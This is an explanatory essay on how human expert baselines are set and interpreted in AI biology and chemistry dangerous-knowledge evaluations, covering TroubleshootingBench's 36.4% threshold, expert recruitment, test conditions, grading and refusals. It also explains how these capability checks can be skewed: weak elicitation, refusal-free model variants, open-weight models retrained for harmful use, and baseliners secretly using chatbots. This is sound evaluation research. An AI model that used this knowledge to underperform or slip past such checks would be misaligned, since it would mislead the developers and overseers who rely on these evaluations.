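# Expert human baselines in dangerous-knowledge tests of AI: how the 80th-percentile threshold is set and what it means

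## What an expert baseline is and why these tests need one

Before releasing a large AI model, developers test whether it has knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, mostly in biology and chemistry. In one such test, OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the model has to find and correct the mistake in a biological laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on safety testing that OpenAI issued with the model, includes results from this test. It also reports that twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test, and that the 80th-percentile score in that group was 36.4%.

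Suppose a new model scores 40%. Someone outside the field cannot tell from this number whether to be alarmed. It would be a failing mark in most schools, but it is higher than most of the 12 scientists scored. Neither comparison is enough on its own to conclude that the model is harmless or that it is close to a dangerous expert.

TroubleshootingBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with settled answers that testers can put to different models. A dangerous-knowledge benchmark covers knowledge that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The experts who take the test for comparison are called baseliners, and together they form the expert pool. The expert baseline is a single number that summarises their scores. It can be the median, which is the middle score in the pool, or a consensus baseline, which is the score of the experts' combined answers. On TroubleshootingBench, it is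 the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%.

A percentile is a position in a ranking, not the share of questions someone gets right, though readers easily confuse the two. The 80th-percentile expert score is the score that about four in five experts in the pool do not exceed. In a pool of 12, two or three experts score above it. On TroubleshootingBench, a scientist could be at the 80th percentile and still miss almost two thirds of the questions.

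### Why a raw score means little by itself

Much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the form of its questions. When a multiple-choice question has four options and one right answer, random guessing scores 25%. When it has five options, several of which can be right, and only the exact set gets credit, there are 31 possible answers and guessing scores about 3%. On short open-answer questions, guessing scores close to zero because there are no options to pick from.

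ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions by the research organisation FutureHouse on faults in published laboratory protocols, shows how large this effect can be. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 gives multiple-choice scores of 73% for a near-final version of its model o1-preview and 81% for the final one. OpenAI then rewrote the same questions so that the model had to write a short answer. The *o1 System Card* of December 2024 reports that every model tested on this version, including o1-preview, scored below the median expert's 42%. Some of the fall may come from scoring, because the September figures rest on 32 attempts at each question.

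Human scores also fall when questions can have more than one right answer. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, OpenAI put the average human score at 40% when each question had one right answer. After SecureBio allowed several right answers, the reported human score was 22.1%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second is a median of domain experts, but OpenAI confirms that the change made the test harder.

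The content of these tests matters as much as their form, because several of them aim at tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. A baker, for example, knows by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, which is hard to convey in a recipe. OpenAI built a multiple-choice test of this kind of knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI describes some of the questions as "obscure to anyone not working in the field", meaning that to answer them someone would have to track down whoever wrote the relevant papers or know people in the field. Others concern faults that only someone who had tried the protocol would recognise. Nearly everyone should be expected to score low on such questions, including very good biologists from a neighbouring specialty.

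So the hypothetical 40% has no fixed meaning. The table compares it with OpenAI's human figures for four tests in the GPT-5 card.

| Test | Form of question | Human figure | Where a score of 40% would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | Short open answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Slightly above the 80th-percentile expert |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short open answer | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Slightly below the median expert |
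| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Far below the 80th-percentile expert |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | Multiple choice, several right answers | 22.1% (median) | Nearly twice the median expert |

An expert score is one of several references that a tester could use. Another is the guessing rate, and a model that scores no higher than this has shown no knowledge. Testers can also measure progress by comparing a model with an earlier one. In the December card, OpenAI reports that o1 beat its predecessor GPT-4o by 18 points on the virology questions, but this doesn't show whether o1 is dangerous unless we already know whether GPT-4o was. Novice scores are in one respect the most natural reference, since the usual worry is about what an untrained person could do with a model's help. On questions this obscure, however,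 untrained people would score near the guessing rate, and almost any competent model would beat them.

Experts are the more demanding comparison. The argument for using them is roughly that an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon lacks, among other things, an experienced adviser, and a model that answers questions as well as a real adviser might fill that gap. The expert baseline is an attempt to quantify how well a real adviser would answer. It cannot establish whether answering test questions amounts to advising someone.

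### High capability and the indicative threshold

OpenAI uses these tests to find out whether a model has reached a level it calls High. The *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, defines a model as High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

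A novice in that definition is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that the framework counts only help beyond what that person could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The definition covers known threats, while help with inventing a highly dangerous new threat belongs to a higher level, Critical. Throughout the framework, the harm OpenAI has in mind is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it externally, along with tighter security controls.

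This definition does not mention experts, percentiles or test scores. OpenAI links it to these through what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that stand in for the capability itself. Each test has an indicative threshold, a level of performance that the company has set in advance as a sign that a model *may* have reached High or Critical. The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgment on all the available evidence. The group's recommendations go to the company's leadership, which can reject them.

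Comparing a model's score with an indicative threshold starts an inquiry or helps to close one, but it does not classify the model. The framework also doesn't specify which tests count or where their thresholds lie, as an outside reader pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The numbers are in the system cards. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold" and calls the other human figures just baselines.

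### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

A tester can use the same threshold for two quite different arguments. One of them aims to show that a dangerous capability is absent:

1. A model that could bring a novice to a working weapon would score at least as high as a good expert on this test.
2. This model, tested at its best, scores lower.
3. So this model could not bring a novice to a working weapon.

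The other argument is meant to show that the capability is present, and it needs a different first premise, that *any* model which scores as high as a good expert could enable a novice to build a working weapon. This is a much stronger claim. Knowledge may well be necessary for the task, but few people would call it sufficient, because the novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In OpenAI's December 2024 card, every model beat the median expert on the tacit-knowledge test, yet OpenAI concluded that its models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills which the models cannot replace.

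The argument for absence has the better first premise, though a model might still do poorly on the test's questions and well on the ones that matter to an attacker. Its weak point is the second premise, because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Testers try to prevent this by using versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous questions and by improving the prompts and tools, a process called elicitation. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. This makes absence harder to prove, but it does not weaken the argument for presence, which a higher true score would only strengthen.

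The company says in its framework that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that really have the capability, and it matters when arguing that a model has the capability. An argument that a model lacks the capability depends on recall, which is the share of capable models that the test flags. Raising the bar on a single test flags fewer harmless models but also misses more dangerous ones. A knowledge test seems unlikely to have high precision wherever the bar is set, but a fairly low bar could plausibly give it high recall.

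On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that the default model lacks High capability because it stayed below the indicative thresholds. That result was not enough, because an attacker could retrain the model, so OpenAI retrained a copy for harmful use itself. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version did not reach High either. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which had passed the 63% expert score on the tacit-knowledge test. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 as High as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. This is a reasonable way to act when a score no longer supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even if nobody has shown that the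 model has it.

### How expert scores entered the system cards

OpenAI's first policy of this kind, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 18, 2023. Under it, the company sorted models into four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. By September 2024, it was using "indicators" that tied test results to those levels. It gradually introduced expert scores after that, as can be seen in the tacit-knowledge test.

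OpenAI's September 12, 2024, card for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini lists the test under the question of whether models can answer "as well as experts", but it gives only the models' scores, all between 66.7% and 70.0%, and no expert score. Elsewhere in the card, 44 biologists compared models' answers with human experts' answers to long questions about biological threats. They made 5,575 comparisons, and o1-preview won 72% on accuracy. This win rate measures which answers the biologists preferred, not how many questions an expert would get right, so it can't serve as a baseline for an accuracy score.

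The September card gave no expert score for the tacit-knowledge test. The card for the full o1 model, published on December 5, 2024, reported a score of 57% for the median expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. If the scoring had stayed the same, every model in the September card, including the older GPT-4o, had already scored above the median expert. OpenAI had also recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to take the open-ended ProtocolQA test.

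The 63% figure is absent from the September and December cards. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* of January 31, 2025 gives it as the 80th-percentile score of PhD experts, replacing the median. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) was published on February 25, too late to be the source of the figure. OpenAI gave no reason for the switch when it introduced the new number. The switch raised the threshold by six points, which makes it slightly easier to argue that a capability is absent. One version of o3-mini fell below the new threshold, but the change was small in practice because all the other models in the comparison still passed. The consensus figure for ProtocolQA also changed between the two cards, from 57% to 54%, again without explanation, although the number of scientists was still 19.

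OpenAI (2025) first used version 2 of the framework, with its indicative thresholds, for o3 and o4-mini, in a card dated April 16. It kept the 63% and 80% figures, reported that both models had passed the first but not the second, and judged that neither had reached High. By the GPT-5 card in August, four of the five biological tests had a human score for comparison, the newest being the 36.4%.

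## Who counts as an expert, and how they are recruited

The 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench comes from 12 people whom OpenAI describes only as "independent PhD experts". A doctorate shows that someone has completed a research project in some field, but not that they studied the field being tested, still work in a laboratory, or know anything about weapons. Test makers call people experts for any of these qualifications, and a scientist who has one can be close to a layperson on another.

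### Four meanings of the word

In the broadest sense, an expert is someone with a doctorate in a field such as biology or chemistry. A recruiter can verify a doctorate in minutes, which probably explains why this definition is so common, but testers apply it inconsistently. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues), a set of difficult science questions from OpenAI, counts doctoral candidates as "PhD scientists", yet a caption in the same paper states that every expert behind the research questions holds a relevant PhD. In *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments, 74.4% of the people who supplied the "expert-level" baseline have doctorates, 17.9% have a master's degree and 7.7% have a bachelor's.

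Specialists in the exact topic are much rarer. SecureBio looked for them when it needed a human score for its Virology Capabilities Test. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says the comparison was with virologists "in their narrow area of expertise". This matters because virology covers many viruses and techniques, and a virologist may know one method well but have only read about another.

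Neither qualification guarantees practical skill, which comes from wet-lab work, meaning work with liquids, cells and other physical material. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of decisions during laboratory work, chose its 22 contributors for relevant hands-on experience. By position, they included eight laboratory specialists, six postdocs and four PhD researchers, and everyone had spent at least three years in a laboratory. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory protocols, used reviewers who had a relevant PhD and at least three years' work as a scientist. These people wrote or reviewed questions and did not supply a human score, but a tester could recruit baseliners by the same criteria. The criteria don't limit how long ago the experience ended, so a professor who last ran an experiment 15 years ago could meet them.

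Experience with dangerous agents in national security work is a different kind of expertise from a biology PhD and lab experience. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 100 people research tasks related to biological threats, half of them using GPT-4 and half using only the internet. Fifty of the participants were "biology experts" with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience. The grader, from Gryphon Scientific, had a PhD in virology and more than a decade of work assessing threats from dual-use research, and many of the 50 were probably beginners by that standard.

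People with a security background mostly design tests, grade answers and probe models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism helped shape the company's understanding of the threat, while trainers with master's degrees and PhDs in biology helped create and validate the evaluation data. When OpenAI tested o1, experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, judged whether the model could help design new threats. However, the GPT-5 system card does not mention a security background for any of the people who produced its human scores, so as far as outsiders can tell, the thresholds reflect how research scientists perform.

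### What the tests hold and who sat them

The table lists four dangerous-knowledge benchmarks. For historical context, it also includes GPQA, a general science test that developers were using to compare AI models with PhD experts before most of the other benchmarks existed.

| Test | What the questions cover | Who wrote them | Whose scores form the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 laboratory protocols that are not online, with three open questions on each | Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering | 12 independent PhD experts, fields not given |
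| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Errors in published protocols, 108 open questions | FutureHouse, with changes by OpenAI | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of wet-lab work |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Practical know-how at each stage of creating a biological threat, multiple choice | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | PhD experts, number not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology problems, 322 questions, 221 of them with an image | 68 contributors | Virologists, each on questions from their own speciality |
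| GPQA | Difficult questions across the sciences, multiple choice | PhD experts | PhD-level experts |

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked each question writer to copy out protocols they had personally used, and to change at least several steps of any that came from a publication. The writer then introduced a subtle or realistic mistake, described the failed result, and asked what had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed the questions. Using personal or altered protocols makes it unlikely that a model saw the answers during training, but it also makes the test harder for the baseliners, who have to diagnose failures in procedures that someone else adapted and that they may never have run.

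ProtocolQA should be easier for a scientist with general training, because it uses common published protocols and OpenAI calls the errors in them "egregious". The human scores are consistent with this, since the median scientist on ProtocolQA did better than the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench. But different people took the two tests, so the gap could also mean that OpenAI recruited a stronger group for ProtocolQA, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. ProtocolQA's successor in *LABBench2* (2026) is somewhat closer to TroubleshootingBench's harder design, because contracted experts write the questions, partly from their own unpublished protocols.

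The tacit-knowledge test has the least detailed description of its expert pool. OpenAI kept the questions unpublished, which protects them from leaking. But it does not state in either the GPT-5 card or the o1 card of December 2024 how many people produced the expert scores or what they had worked on. This omission matters more here than it would elsewhere because the questions cover all five stages in OpenAI's account of how someone creates a biological threat, and an ordinary research biologist has no reason to have worked on some of those stages. So the 63% threshold could come from virologists, general biologists or people with Gryphon's background, and it would mean something different in each case. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, lists unclear levels of human expertise among the known faults of developers' reports.

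SecureBio has published much more about how it made its virology test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions based on their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

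Some of the published figures for this test conflict. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists who helped develop it as 57, not 68, perhaps because it counts a different kind of contribution. OpenAI runs a set of 350 questions, and it describes 22.1% as the median score, while SecureBio's post describes it as an average. These differences do not change the general picture that virologists get fewer than a quarter of the questions right, but they leave it unclear exactly what a model has beaten.

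The origin of GPQA's human score is similarly unclear. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023, against an expert baseline of 70%, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. They credit the 70% to the paper that introduced GPQA. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a press report in which OpenAI's own scholars scored "just under 70%" on the hardest part of the test. Two groups may have happened to score about the same, or one group's score may have been attributed to the other. Either way, "the expert score on GPQA" does not fully identify which experts the models outscored.

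### Why writers and baseliners should be different people

Someone who wrote a question knows the answer, so a pool that includes the writers will score too high. *SciPredict* recruited a separate group of baseliners for this or a similar reason. OpenAI describes the 12 scientists as "independent", which presumably means that they did not help write the questions. SecureBio does not say in its post whether the virologists who took its test had also contributed to it. It gave each of them a personal selection of questions, so it could easily have left out any that they had seen.

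However, separation excludes the person best qualified to answer each question. If a question rests on a mistake that one scientist learned to avoid over several years, that scientist is the expert on it, and everyone else is answering from more general experience. This is unavoidable in a test of tacit knowledge, but it means that an expert baseline shows how well scientists solve each other's problems. A scientist with a low score may still be very good at solving their own.

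The answer key also comes from people. SecureBio says that each answer in its test is one that a few virologists agreed on, and that individual virologists were worse at finding these answers than it had expected. A baseliner who disagrees with the key is probably wrong, but laboratories differ in how they work, and some of the lost marks may reflect reasonable differences in practice.

### Where the experts come from

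SecureBio found many of its question writers at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where its staff talked to dozens of virologists and, SecureBio reports, got a lot of interest. It recruited others by cold email, but found the project harder to explain that way. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and on average they had almost six. The minimum is low, since a second-year doctoral student could meet it, but the average suggests that most contributors were well past it.

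Recruiting at a conference reaches people who are active in the field now, which suits a test of current practice, but it tends to miss technicians and anyone whose employer does not pay for travel. Cold email works best with scientists whose addresses are public, mostly academics who publish. Both methods also depend on volunteers, who might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. However, SecureBio asked some of its participants whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no.

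Referrals narrow the group in another way. In its information sheet for question writers, SecureBio offered contributors $200 for each new specialist they recommended who wrote at least five questions good enough for the final set. The condition is sensible because it rewards contributors for recommending someone competent, not just someone willing. But scientists mostly know the people they trained with, who learned the same methods from the same supervisors. Ten experts from two laboratories may therefore provide much less independent evidence than ten from ten laboratories.

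Testers also recruit through contractors and online marketplaces. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), SecureBio's benchmark of longer biological tasks that people and models solve by writing code, the researchers recruited baseliners on the freelance platform Upwork. Baseliners needed a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of Python programming, and the researchers checked their CVs. Between 9 and 13 people supplied the human score for each task. They were paid $200 for each completed task, which is $40 an hour for someone who used the full five hours allowed. That rate may well attract a recent PhD between jobs, but it seems unlikely to attract a senior scientist at a drug company.

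Employers' rules, as well as money, can keep experts from taking part. SecureBio warns recruits that some employers restrict paid outside work, but adds that many contracts allow exceptions. It offers to discuss another form of acknowledgement with anyone who cannot take payment. Such restrictions probably affect staff at companies and government laboratories more than those at universities. If so, they reduce recruitment from the group most likely to have worked with dangerous agents professionally.

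Testers seem to find such people through personal contacts and specialist firms. Gryphon found the virologists and molecular biologists whose experiences OpenAI turned into 50 open-ended questions on tacit knowledge. A senior member of OpenAI's National Security team found nine specialists for the nuclear tests of o1, and OpenAI screened them for experience in industry and government. They also took a 20-question quiz, which tested their understanding of OpenAI's risk levels, not their knowledge of nuclear weapons. A personal network can reach people who would never answer an advertisement, but the choice of experts then depends on whom one person knows. This problem is worse in a small field. One nuclear engineer, Jake Hecla, wrote all 309 multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's two nuclear knowledge tests.

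Most of these selection effects are plausible guesses, because testers seldom measure them. OpenAI noticed one in its 2024 study with GPT-4. It sought 50 students, and the only academic requirement was one university biology course. The group was more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. OpenAI attributed this to how it recruited participants and drew no strong conclusions from comparing the students with the experts. Since recruitment can produce an unrepresentative group even of students, who are easy to find, there is little reason to assume that a pool of 12 PhD scientists represents PhD scientists in general.

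Selection can continue after recruitment. When biologists compared o1's long answers with those of human experts, OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three that had scored highest in an earlier study. The human answers were therefore better than those of a typical expert in that study.

### Is a protein engineer an expert on viruses?

A scientist who designs new proteins may have a doctorate in biology and ten years of daily laboratory work, yet never have grown a virus. If a tester gives her a question about a failed virology experiment, she is an expert by degree and practical experience but not by speciality.

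The question writers for TroubleshootingBench included virologists and protein engineers. OpenAI does not state which fields the 12 baseliners came from, or whether they all answered questions from every field. If they did, some of the low scores came from people answering questions outside their speciality.

How much this matters depends on the question. Many laboratory steps are common to most of biology, so a protein engineer might well notice a badly homogenised sample. Her training would help her much less with a question that depends on how a particular virus behaves. The Virology Capabilities Test consists mainly of questions that should be hard for her, because SecureBio left out the general methods. SecureBio's information sheet defines a difficult question as one that a trained biologist from a different field could not easily answer after "fairly serious literature review". If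 the protein engineer did well on the test, SecureBio would have reason to think its questions were too easy.

If we want to know whether the model knows more than a typical working biologist, a protein engineer belongs in the pool for virology questions, because the model has to answer questions in every field and gets no credit for having a speciality. But the experts are there to stand in for the adviser a novice lacks, and anyone who needed help with a virus would choose a virologist over a protein engineer if they could find one. Her score on virology questions mainly shows how far her speciality is from virology.

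Including her probably lowers the human score, and therefore the threshold, by an amount that depends on the rest of the pool. A lower threshold barely weakens the argument that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, because a model that cannot match even a partly mismatched pool has done poorly. It does weaken the argument that a model that passes is as good as a real adviser.

SecureBio avoids the problem by asking virologists to name their areas of expertise and then giving each of them questions from those areas. It also tailored the questions to each expert for two related tests. Experts scored 30.8% on the human pathogens test and 32.4% on the molecular biology test, according to a table in the GPT-5 card. *SciPredict* also matched baseliners to topics, so that a low score would not simply reflect "domain mismatch".

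Matching also has weaknesses. SecureBio relied on the virologists' own accounts of their expertise, and people can overrate how well they know a method. Because each virologist answers different questions, their scores are not directly comparable, and SecureBio has to compare the model with each virologist on that person's questions alone. But the virologists scored only about 22% on subjects they had chosen themselves, so mismatched specialities cannot fully explain low human scores on tests like these.

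Another remedy is to prepare the person for the question. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, recruited 24 baseliners with directly related experience and still paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review of it before starting. This would help our protein engineer with anything virologists have published, but much less with tacit knowledge, which by definition is mostly not in the literature.

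Experts can also be poorly matched to the form of the task. The baseliners for *ABC-Bench* were biologists with programming experience, but several made coding errors, and for two of the three tasks a biologist would normally use a design tool or work by hand. Their scores may understate their knowledge of biology. The paper states that there is "no consensus" on who counts as an expert and that different groups will get different results. It appropriately claims only that models can match or exceed many members of a group one would expect to do well.

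That seems the right way to read the 36.4% too, at least until OpenAI publishes the fields of its 12 scientists. Our protein engineer can reasonably judge faulty laboratory technique but is a poor substitute for a virologist. A test that covers both laboratory technique and virology would ideally report her score on each separately.

Scientists can ask colleagues for help with problems outside their speciality. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post recalls that he and his fellow doctoral researchers took their failed experiments to several people, each with long experience of a particular technique. A fairer human comparison might therefore be a group whose members can consult each other. A protein engineer's limited knowledge of virology would matter much less if another member of the group was a virologist. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000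 grant, awarded in March 2025, to study how such a group performs on the Virology Capabilities Test.

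## How the experts are tested, and what reports disclose

An expert baseline depends on the conditions of the test as well as on who takes it. Virologists would probably score higher on SecureBio's test if they could consult each other, even though none of them would know any more virology. More time, a web search or better pay might also raise their scores.

The obvious rule, to test people and models under the same conditions, is hard to follow literally because people, unlike models, get tired and need an incentive to concentrate. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard proposed in August 2025, is based on the more useful idea that testers can underestimate people for the same reasons that they underestimate models. A developer may spend weeks on prompts and tools to get the best out of a model. If it then gives scientists an awkward form and too little time, their scores will be too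 low. A model could then beat them without being as good as an expert, which would lead the developer to overstate the risk.

### Matching the conditions

Ideally, the experts and the model answer the same questions, but on a long test this takes each expert many hours. One person who spent seven and a half minutes on each of TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions would need almost 20 hours. OpenAI does not state in the GPT-5 card whether each of the 12 scientists answered all 156. If each answered only some, those who happened to get easier protocols would rank higher, and the 80th-percentile score would partly reflect luck.

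Letting experts skip questions can change their scores even more. Suppose an expert who may skip anything outside her field answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right. She has scored 50% on the questions she attempted but 20% on the whole test. It would be unfair to compare her 50% with the score of a model that had to answer all 100. The tester should either score the model on the same 40 questions or count the expert's skipped questions as wrong.

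Equal time for models and experts is harder to define. A model may need two minutes for an answer that takes an expert twenty, and a two-minute limit would mostly measure how fast the expert reads and types. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that testers try, in many cases, to reproduce the conditions a potential attacker would face. Someone planning an attack could question a model for weeks, and a human adviser could think about a hard problem overnight. Generous limits for both therefore seem more appropriate than equal ones.

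The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. An expert normally answers each question once, but a model can answer it many times, and the tester can either average the results or keep the best. In one of the fictional examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a model averages 52.6% over five runs but scores 63.7% when the tester gives it more computing resources and keeps the best of five answers. If the experts had scored 60% with one attempt each, the model would be below them on the first score and above them on the second.

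Internet access may have affected one comparison with experts. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that only one tested version, an o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse dangerous questions, beat the median expert's 42% on the open-ended ProtocolQA. On the tacit-knowledge test, browsing raised the score of the o3 version intended for release by 7% but did not help o4-mini. OpenAI does not state whether the scientists could search the web. If they could, any model without browsing was at a disadvantage; otherwise, the browsing model had an advantage over them.

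Experts may also need the software they use at work and a test format that suits people, since testers usually design these tests for models. They also need a reason to try, because a scientist who gets a flat fee for finishing a test earns more per hour by rushing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a fictional example of a well-run baseline in which experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50, $100 or $200 for scoring above 60%, 70% or 80%. In the example, 14 of the 15 experts rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. People have a motive to overstate their effort, so the bonuses are probably a better reason to believe the experts tried than the ratings are.

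### One right answer or several

Test conditions can greatly affect human scores. In the clearest example, the human score on SecureBio's virology questions fell from 40% in OpenAI's April 2025 system card to 22.1% in its GPT-5 system card, once test takers had to find every right answer instead of choosing one.

This is so much harder because one wrong judgment makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose each question has five statements, and someone judges any one of them correctly 74% of the time. If errors are independent, that person gets all five right with probability 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Someone who judges single statements correctly 85% of the time gets all five right about 44% of the time, which is twice the score for being only 11 percentage points better at judging a statement. SecureBio's questions may not fit these assumptions exactly, but in any test of this kind, small differences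 in knowledge can produce large differences in score. An expert who scores 22% may therefore know a good deal about most of the questions.

Models also lose points, some more than others. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) presents the two sets of results for o1 and o3 side by side.

| | One answer chosen | Several right answers |
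|---|---|---|
| Human figure | 40% (average) | 22.1% (median) |
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

When each question had one answer to choose, o3 scored no better than its predecessor, o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that this easier version may have been saturated, meaning that strong models had reached a ceiling and the test could no longer separate them. On the harder version, o3 scored nine points higher than o1. Its lead over the human figure grew from 19 points on the easier version to about 22, while o1's lead fell to about 13.

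Both models beat the experts either way, so the change of format did not affect that conclusion. But if a weaker model scored 30% on the harder version, it would beat the experts who took that version, yet a tester who compared its score with the older figure of 40% would conclude that it did much worse than the experts.

The drop in the human score is an inexact measure of the format's effect, partly because it compares an average with a median. Reed and colleagues also note that the April card used an early version of the test, whose questions differed slightly from the final ones, and OpenAI does not state whether the same virologists took both versions. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain most of a fall of almost 18 points, especially since o1 lost 24 and o3 lost 15.

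### Who grades the open answers

A computer can mark multiple-choice answers from a key, but open answers require judgment. Because expert graders are slow and expensive, developers often use another model to grade these answers. OpenAI did this for its long questions about biological threats, which have no expert baseline. It used o1-preview with a detailed rubric that OpenAI had written with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI checked the model's grades with a biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's comments.

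OpenAI does not report how often this grader and the expert agreed. Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, it reports that people agreed about 75% of the time with a model that checks factual claims in ordinary conversations. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. So a moderate agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that a grader is bad, and readers also need information about the disagreements.

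*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a fictional example of a fuller check. Three experts with doctorates in microbiology independently grade 192 of the model's 1,920 answers, chosen at random. Their grades correlate with the automatic ones at about 0.8 on average, and they find no egregious errors. In a related example, the automatic grader scores each answer five times and the tester takes the median, which reduces the effect of an occasional unusual grade.

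These checks show whether a grader is accurate on models' answers. An expert baseline also requires the grader to treat people and models alike, which is harder to ensure. If asked why an experiment failed, a busy scientist might write four words, while a model writes three fluent paragraphs listing several possible causes. A lenient grader may credit the model because one of the causes is right, and a strict grader may reject the scientist's answer for omitting a detail she thought too obvious to mention. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites research in which automatic graders recognised answers from their own family of models and scored them more favourably. It also reports that some test designers find open questions easier for models than questions with several right answers, because good writing can make up for limited knowledge.

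The best protection against uneven grading is to mix the experts' answers with the model's, hide who wrote each one, and grade them all by the same rubric. OpenAI may have done this, but the GPT-5 card does not show it. The card includes two open-answer tests with expert scores, ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI does not state who or what graded the answers on either. A gap of a few points between a model's score and the 36.4% threshold could therefore come partly from the grading.

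### Hidden AI help and refusals

Baseliners who take the test at home can paste the questions into a chatbot, and even a perfect grader cannot tell from the answers that they did. This is worse than using an ordinary search, because the baseline should show what people can do without a model. If many baseliners cheat this way, the tester is in effect comparing a new model with an old one.

In a small pool, a few experts secretly using AI could make the threshold too high. Suppose three of the 12 scientists behind the 36.4% figure had used a chatbot that outscored everyone else. With those three in the top places, the 80th-percentile score would be close to the chatbot's own, though the median would move much less. A model that matched a good expert could then stay below the threshold. Most flaws in testing people, such as low pay or short deadlines, lower the baseline and make a developer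 too cautious. Hidden AI help raises the baseline and makes a developer not cautious enough, which is more worrying for safety.

Nothing in the published figures suggests that experts have copied answers from AI models on a large scale. A virologist who copied every answer from a model as strong as o1 would have scored about 35% on SecureBio's harder version, while the median score was 22.1%. But we can infer little from this comparison about the top scorers, who matter most for an 80th-percentile threshold.

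A ban on AI tools is hard to enforce. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a fictional example in which the baseliners work remotely and may use the internet but not AI assistants, but it does not explain how the tester would detect violations. Supervised sessions would help, though they would cost more and exclude experts who live far away. When models browse the web during ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocks certain sites, uses a classifier to flag cheating and reviews every flagged case by hand. It describes no such check on the scientists.

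Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a tester marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the score doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to give it. In the April 2025 card, OpenAI reports that the versions of o3 and o4-mini intended for release refused all the operational planning steps in its long questions. Versions trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category.

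Suppose a model refuses 10 questions out of 100 and answers 72 of the other 90 correctly. Its score is 72% if refusals count as wrong, 80% if they are left out, and 82% if they count as right. The consensus baseline on the tacit-knowledge test is 80%, so the model would fall below it under the first rule, match it under the second and exceed it under the third.

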